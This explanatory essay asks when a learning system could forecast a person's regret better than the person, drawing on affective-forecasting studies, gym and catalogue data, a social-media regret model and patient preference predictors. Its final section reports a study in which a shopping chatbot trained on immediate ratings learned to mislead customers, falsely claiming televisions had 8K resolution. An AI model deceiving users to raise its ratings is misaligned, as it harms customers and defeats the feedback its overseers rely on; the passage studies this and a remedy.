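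Someone who buys an expensive exercise bike at three in the morning and wants to return it at breakfast probably meets most of these conditions. They know the price and what else they could do with the money, and their values are unlikely to have changed overnight. If they still feel the same a month later, that is good reason for a learner to hold the next such order until morning. Harman's fourteen-year-old and the army recruit do not meet the conditions, because the choice would shape the person who later judges it.

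A lack of regret is weaker evidence than regret. The choice may have been good, but the person may also have never seen the alternative, come to terms with a bad result, or still believe something false. Even when the conditions hold, using regret to check a learner's choices would be safer than rewarding the learner for reducing it, because the reward would give the learner an incentive to break those conditions.

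## When a learner can forecast regret better than the person

Someone about to order an exercise bike at three in the morning can try to imagine how they will feel about it at breakfast. A learner with records of their past purchases can forecast the same thing. The better forecaster is the one that comes closer to the regret the person later reports, even if that regret is unwarranted.

### Where forecasts go wrong

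A smaller decision comes up more often. Every night someone watches one more episode of a series, and the next morning they rate how much they regret it, from 0 to 10. A forecast from the night before can miss that rating for several reasons:

- *Bias* is the average gap between the forecasts and the ratings. Someone who usually expects a 2 and reports a 3.5 has a bias of 1.5 points.
- *Variance* measures how much the forecasts scatter for no good reason, as when someone expects a 1 or a 3 on two identical evenings depending on their mood.
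- *Missing information* is anything relevant that the forecaster could have known but doesn't, such as that the next day is a holiday.
- *Noise* is what nobody could have known, such as a car alarm at five in the morning.

Let Y be the rating and F the forecast. Let K be the best forecast anyone could make with all the information that exists that night, and A the best forecast from what this forecaster knows. Then:

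Y − F = (Y − K) + (K − A) + (A − F)

Here Y − K is noise, K − A comes from missing information, and A − F is the forecaster's own error, which consists of bias and random scatter. If we square both sides and average over many evenings, the products of different gaps disappear. Noise averages zero whatever anyone knew. K − A averages zero over all the evenings that look the same to this forecaster, so it can't correlate with a forecast that uses only what the forecaster knew. If the bias is the same every evening, that leaves:

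Average squared error = noise + cost of missing information + bias² + variance

Both forecasters face the same noise, so it cancels when we compare them. The learner forecasts better if its other three terms add up to less than the person's. In this invented example, the person has all the available information and the learner doesn't.

| Forecaster | Bias² | Variance | Missing information | Total |
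|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a bias of 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Learner with a bias of 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.04 |
| Person with a bias of 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The learner forecasts regret more accurately than the first person, even though it has less information about the evening, because that person uses their information poorly. It is less accurate than the person with the smaller bias. The learner and the person are equally accurate when the person's bias is about 1.02.

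The learner could do better still by asking the first person for a forecast and adding 1.5 points to it. That removes the bias and keeps the person's information, so only the variance of 1 remains. The learner would have to estimate the correction from past evenings. If noise also has a variance of 1, an estimate from 20 evenings adds (1 + 1) / 20 = 0.1 to the error, bringing it to 1.1.

### What favours the learner

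With only two past evenings, estimating the correction would add 1 instead of 0.1, and the total of 2 would hardly improve on the learner's own forecast. Repeated decisions therefore help the learner a lot, but it doesn't have that help with decisions people rarely repeat, such as whether to take a job abroad at 25.

Other people's records can make up for a new user's short history if people tend to make the same mistake. If nearly everyone underestimates their regret about late nights by 1.5 points, the learner can correct a new user's first forecast. If half of them underestimate it and half overestimate it by the same amount, the average correction is zero, which doesn't help the new user.

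The learner also needs some morning ratings, because a viewing record alone can't show whether the person loves the series or feels awful about it every morning.

Private information gives the person an advantage. Suppose they often have early meetings that the learner never hears about, which doubles the error from the learner's missing information to 3. The learner's total error rises to 3.54, and even the first person's badly biased forecast is now more accurate.

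The learner's records also go out of date if the person's standards change. Suppose a new job makes tiredness more of a problem, so the person's average regret rises by 2 points. If the learner was already guessing 0.2 too low, its bias is now 2.2 and its total error is 4.84 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 6.84. The person knows about the job and may adjust their forecast on the first night.

### How people misjudge their own regret

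Most research on self-forecasts is on *affective forecasting*, how people predict their own feelings. Psychologists have often found that people expect events to affect them more strongly than the events actually do. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) extends that finding to regret. In its interviews with subway passengers, those who imagined missing a train expected a near miss to bring much more regret and self-blame than a clear miss. Among passengers who had actually missed a train, how narrowly they missed it made no difference to their regret.

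The researchers found the same thing with a pricing game in which players arranged household products by price in two different orders and bet on one of them. Players expected to feel more regret if the order they had rejected turned out to be right than if both were wrong, but those who lost because the rejected order was right did not feel more regret. The researchers suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, so someone who pays to avoid future regret may not need to.

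The players had received a consolation prize, which may have made losing easier to accept. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran the pricing game without one and got the opposite result. Students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line. Those who imagined a narrow loss marked an average of 104 millimetres, while those who suffered one marked 146. In a card game afterwards, 78% of the students who had really lost narrowly declined an extra gamble, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined it.

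That result has its own weakness, because the researchers left out 12 of the 30 students who narrowly lost. Those 12 suspected a trick or doubted that they would get any money, and they reported less regret, averaging 95. Including them would lower the average from 146 to about 125, which is still above the forecast but by half as much.

Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found that people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation felt less regret than they had predicted. Students who got better marks than expected felt slightly more regret than they had predicted, although that difference was only marginal.

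A learner needs records of regret about the kind of decision it is forecasting, because it can't assume that people exaggerate their future regret. If someone underestimates their regret by 1.5 points and the learner lowers their forecast by another 1.5, the bias doubles and its contribution to the squared error rises from 2.25 to 9.

Some of the apparent bias may also come from how researchers word their questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in 2012 that when people are asked to predict how they will feel in general after an event, they often predict how they will feel about the event instead. When researchers later ask how they feel in general, they may not be thinking about the event, so they report milder feelings. In studies of an election and an exam, people accurately predicted their feelings about the event, and overestimated their feelings only when the later question did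 not mention it.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied in 2013 that the critics had overlooked a good deal of evidence, misclassified some of the studies they reviewed and run flawed experiments. The critics claimed only that the question explained part of the overestimation, so both sides could be partly right. A learner should name the same choice in its questions about the forecast and the later verdict, or it may correct an error that the person never made.

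### Errors that many people share

Some errors do recur in a predictable direction. *Projection bias* is the tendency to expect that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they will. The workers who chose unhealthier snacks for next week when they were hungry now are an example. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) describe it with a weighted average:

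Predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

At α = 0 the person predicts perfectly, and at α = 1 they assume that their tastes won't change. Suppose a heavy coat will be worth £40 to someone over an ordinary winter, but would be worth £100 if every day were as cold as today. With α = 0.4, they predict it will be worth 0.6 × £40 + 0.4 × £100 = £64, so they pay £50 for it and regret it when the weather turns mild.

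In 2007, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang looked for predictable regret in catalogue orders of winter clothing. Returns are a reasonable sign of regret, and people were more likely to return items they had ordered on colder days. A 30°F drop in temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by about 4%. A learner that knew the weather could therefore have forecast some of those returns, but an effect this small would have changed few of its forecasts.

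Gym members make a bigger mistake. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Those on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. In a separate small survey, gym users expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice the average attendance of those members.

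A learner could beat such forecasts by telling every new member to expect the club's average of 4.3 visits a month. The members' bias of about 5 visits makes their mean squared error at least 27. The average would do worse only if the standard deviation of attendance across members was above 5 visits a month, or if the members' forecasts were much less biased than those in the survey.

These figures measure attendance, though, and a member who rarely goes may not regret joining. They may like having the option, or may have chosen the flat fee because paying for each visit would discourage them from going. To forecast regret, a learner would need some members' answers about whether they wished they had bought the pass.

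### Strangers, roommates and parents

If people share many of their reactions, someone else's experience may be a better guide than one's own imagination. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes experiments in which Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 2009. Female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before meeting him, 25 of them predicted how much they would enjoy the date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while the others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then received the other kind of information, so everyone went into the date knowing the same things.

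The stranger's report halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel if a personality test gave them an unflattering result. Students who knew only how one other student had reacted made predictions 63% closer to their later feelings than students who had read the descriptions of the possible results. In the first experiment, 75% of the women still thought after their dates that the profile would have been the better guide.

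The speed-dating result may overstate the accuracy of forecasts based on the stranger's report. Every woman saw the report before the date, and hearing that a man was good company may make him seem so.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (MindBlog, 2009) quotes researchers who say that a stranger's report predicts better than a person's own imagination when people differ little from one another and imagine the future badly, and worse in the opposite case. They don't claim to know which case is more common in everyday life. In terms of the error formula, the report has no bias from imagination, but it doesn't account for how the person differs from the stranger.

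A learner can reduce that cost by averaging many reports. If people's enjoyment of the same date varies with variance d, one stranger's enjoyment misses another person's with an average squared error of 2d, because both people differ from the average. With n strangers it is:

Average squared error = d × (1 + 1/n)

Ten reports reduce the error from 2d to 1.1d, but no number of reports can reduce it below d. To do better, the learner has to find out how this particular person differs from others.

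Friends and relatives can sometimes forecast how a person's choices will turn out better than the person can. MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' current relationships would last. The students were more optimistic and more confident than either group, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Yet the students' ratings of how good the relationship was were better predictors of whether it would last than their roommates' or parents' ratings.

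So the students had the most useful information and drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they thought mainly about the relationship's strengths. A learner could ask them how things were going and make the forecast itself, using their private information but leaving out much of their optimism. Here too, the outcome being forecast isn't regret, since plenty of people are glad that a relationship ended.

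### Forecasting regret about social media

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast regret itself. For seven days, 21 people in their late teens to early thirties used their own social media accounts while an app logged their phone activity and a cheap smartwatch recorded movement, heart rate and skin temperature. After a session, participants rated how much they regretted it from 1 to 7 in a short survey. The researchers collected ratings for 1,445 sessions.

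Regret depended more on whether people overshot their intentions than on how long they spent. In separate models, the coefficient was 0.76 for spending more time than intended and 0.36 for duration. When both were in the same model, the coefficient for overshooting was still 0.72, but the one for duration halved to 0.18. Someone might not regret half an hour they meant to spend, but might regret ten minutes if they only meant to check a message. However, people reported their intentions after the session, in the same survey as their regret, so someone who felt bad about a session may have been more inclined to say it had lasted longer than they intended.

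The researchers then trained a model to predict, before a session began, whether the person's regret about it would be above their own median. Regret was above that median in about a third of sessions. The model used only data from the phone and watch and had no access to people's intentions.

They measured its accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen session with above-median regret as riskier than a randomly chosen session without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average within-person AUC was 0.740 with data from both devices and 0.732 with data from the phone alone, so the watch added almost nothing on average.

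A learner with an AUC of 0.74 would still give many false alarms. Suppose the risk scores for regretted and non-regretted sessions follow bell curves of the same width, and the learner sets its threshold to catch 60% of the regretted sessions. Out of 100 sessions, it would give about 20 correct warnings and 17 false ones.

The model's performance also varied widely between people. It reached an AUC of 0.70, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a practical system, for only 5 of the 19 participants with usable watch data. For people whose data the model had not seen, the average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, depending on the data it used, so records from other people were almost no help to a new user. That is a bad sign for correcting errors that people share in this setting, although a sample of 21 may be too small to reveal them.

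Even 0.74 probably overstates how well the model could forecast. The researchers randomly split each person's sessions into training and test sets, so sessions from the same day could end up in both. The combined model relied mostly on the previous day's screen time and step count, the day of the week and the current day's screen time. In a week-long study, those facts nearly identify the day. The model could have learned from some of Tuesday's sessions that Tuesday was a bad day, then used that to predict the rest. A real forecast made on Tuesday morning couldn't use those sessions because they wouldn't have happened yet.

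The study can't show that the learner forecasts regret better than the person, because its surveys asked people about regret after a session or at the end of the day and never asked them to forecast it. People may have been able to forecast it well. In interviews, some said they regretted sessions most when they were avoiding work, and that they had known at the time they were avoiding it. People also knew what they had intended, the strongest predictor of regret, which the model lacked.

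To test this fairly, researchers would ask people for a forecast before some of their sessions, train the learner only on earlier weeks, and compare both forecasts with the ratings from later weeks. They would also need sessions without the question, since being asked "how much will you regret this?" might make someone put the phone down. If people knew what they would regret but opened the app anyway, they would need help acting on the forecast they already had, and a more accurate one would not be much use to them.

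### Forecasting a patient's choices

Doctors and relatives face a related problem when an unconscious patient needs treatment. In many countries they try to decide as the patient would have, and a *patient preference predictor* is a statistical model that would help them do this. The test is whether the model's prediction matches the patient's stated choice, and the main comparison is with a relative's prediction instead of the patient's own.

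Researchers usually test how well relatives can predict a patient's choices by giving the patient and a relative the same imaginary situation, such as a coma after a stroke. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the relative guesses the patient's answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, relatives guess correctly 54% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports higher agreement, with a median of 71% across the results it collects. In one of the studies it covers, relatives guessed better after listening to the patient discuss their values.

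Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning, with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, which is better than the lower estimates for relatives and about the same as the higher one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite this accuracy as a promising early result.

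Comparing these percentages is risky because they come from different people answering different questions. If 70% of patients would accept a treatment, a rule that always predicts "accept" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual patient. To show that the predictor is better, researchers would have to test it and the relatives against the same patients' answers.

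Earp and colleagues want to train a language model on a patient's own writing and other personal data, so that its forecasts reflect the patient's values. They haven't finished testing a prototype, and they admit that nobody could fully check its forecasts. Some patients leave no record of what they wanted and never recover, and those who do recover may have changed their minds because of the illness.

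In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that such a model has no useful role. If the patient stated their wishes in their messages, the family can read them. If not, the model will fall back on what similar people want and make it sound personal. The worry that such output could be convincing is serious, but the argument leaves out patients whose records contain many weak clues and no clear statement. A family might struggle to combine hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and religion, and simple models combined facts more consistently than Goldberg's clinicians did.

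Both sides could probably accept one proposal that Earp and colleagues discuss, in which the model drafts an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. The patient would have less work to do and would add whatever the model had missed.

A directive can go out of date too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed theirs in ways that were hard to predict. A model of a patient's old preferences would make the same mistake as the old directive.

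### Language models that imitate individuals

To show that personalised predictions are feasible, Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model predicted people's attitudes from interviews with an accuracy of about 85%. That figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. In the study, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer a social survey as each of them would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. The participants matched about 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, and 69% is about 85% of 81%.

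This compares a learner with a person more directly than most of the other evidence does. Participants' current answers predicted what they would say in two weeks better than the model did. The model still came impressively close, given that it had never seen their survey answers, and newer models may come closer. But repeating an opinion is easier than forecasting regret. The participants didn't have to imagine being tired, disappointed or short of money, and those are the situations in which people's self-forecasts go wrong.

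### When the learner influences the forecast

A learner that gives advice can also make a person's self-forecast worse. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the learner is a shopping chatbot that can see the full details of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. Developers often train such chatbots on ratings given at the end of a conversation. Those ratings are partly forecasts, because the customer doesn't yet know whether the product will suit them. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by making the customer too optimistic.

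This happened in simulations. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did.

Liang and colleagues instead let the evaluator see what happens next before giving a rating. Making real people live with bad purchases would be slow and unfair, so a language model simulates the purchase and its result. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer about the product, so praising a bad television can't improve the simulated result or raise the chatbot's rating. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, though an inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give poor advice.

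The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who received a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Participants rated the service after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
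|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were initially equally happy with both chatbots. With the first chatbot, their early ratings were more than a point too high on average and had no significant correlation with how good their purchases were. With the second, the average rating hardly changed over time, and early ratings were higher for better purchases. Both groups had similar customers, so the bias in the early ratings and their lack of information about purchase quality came largely from the chatbot.

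This setting favoured hindsight because the purchases were imaginary, the requirement was fixed in advance, and one fact showed whether a purchase had been a mistake. Simulated hindsight would be much less reliable for a decision like moving abroad, where the simulation would also have to predict how the person's values might change.

The experiment also did not test whether the chatbot could forecast an individual customer's regret. The chatbot didn't need to, because it had product details that the customer lacked. Once it stated them accurately, customers could forecast their own satisfaction fairly well. If a person's main disadvantage is missing information, a learner can often remove that disadvantage by sharing the information it has.
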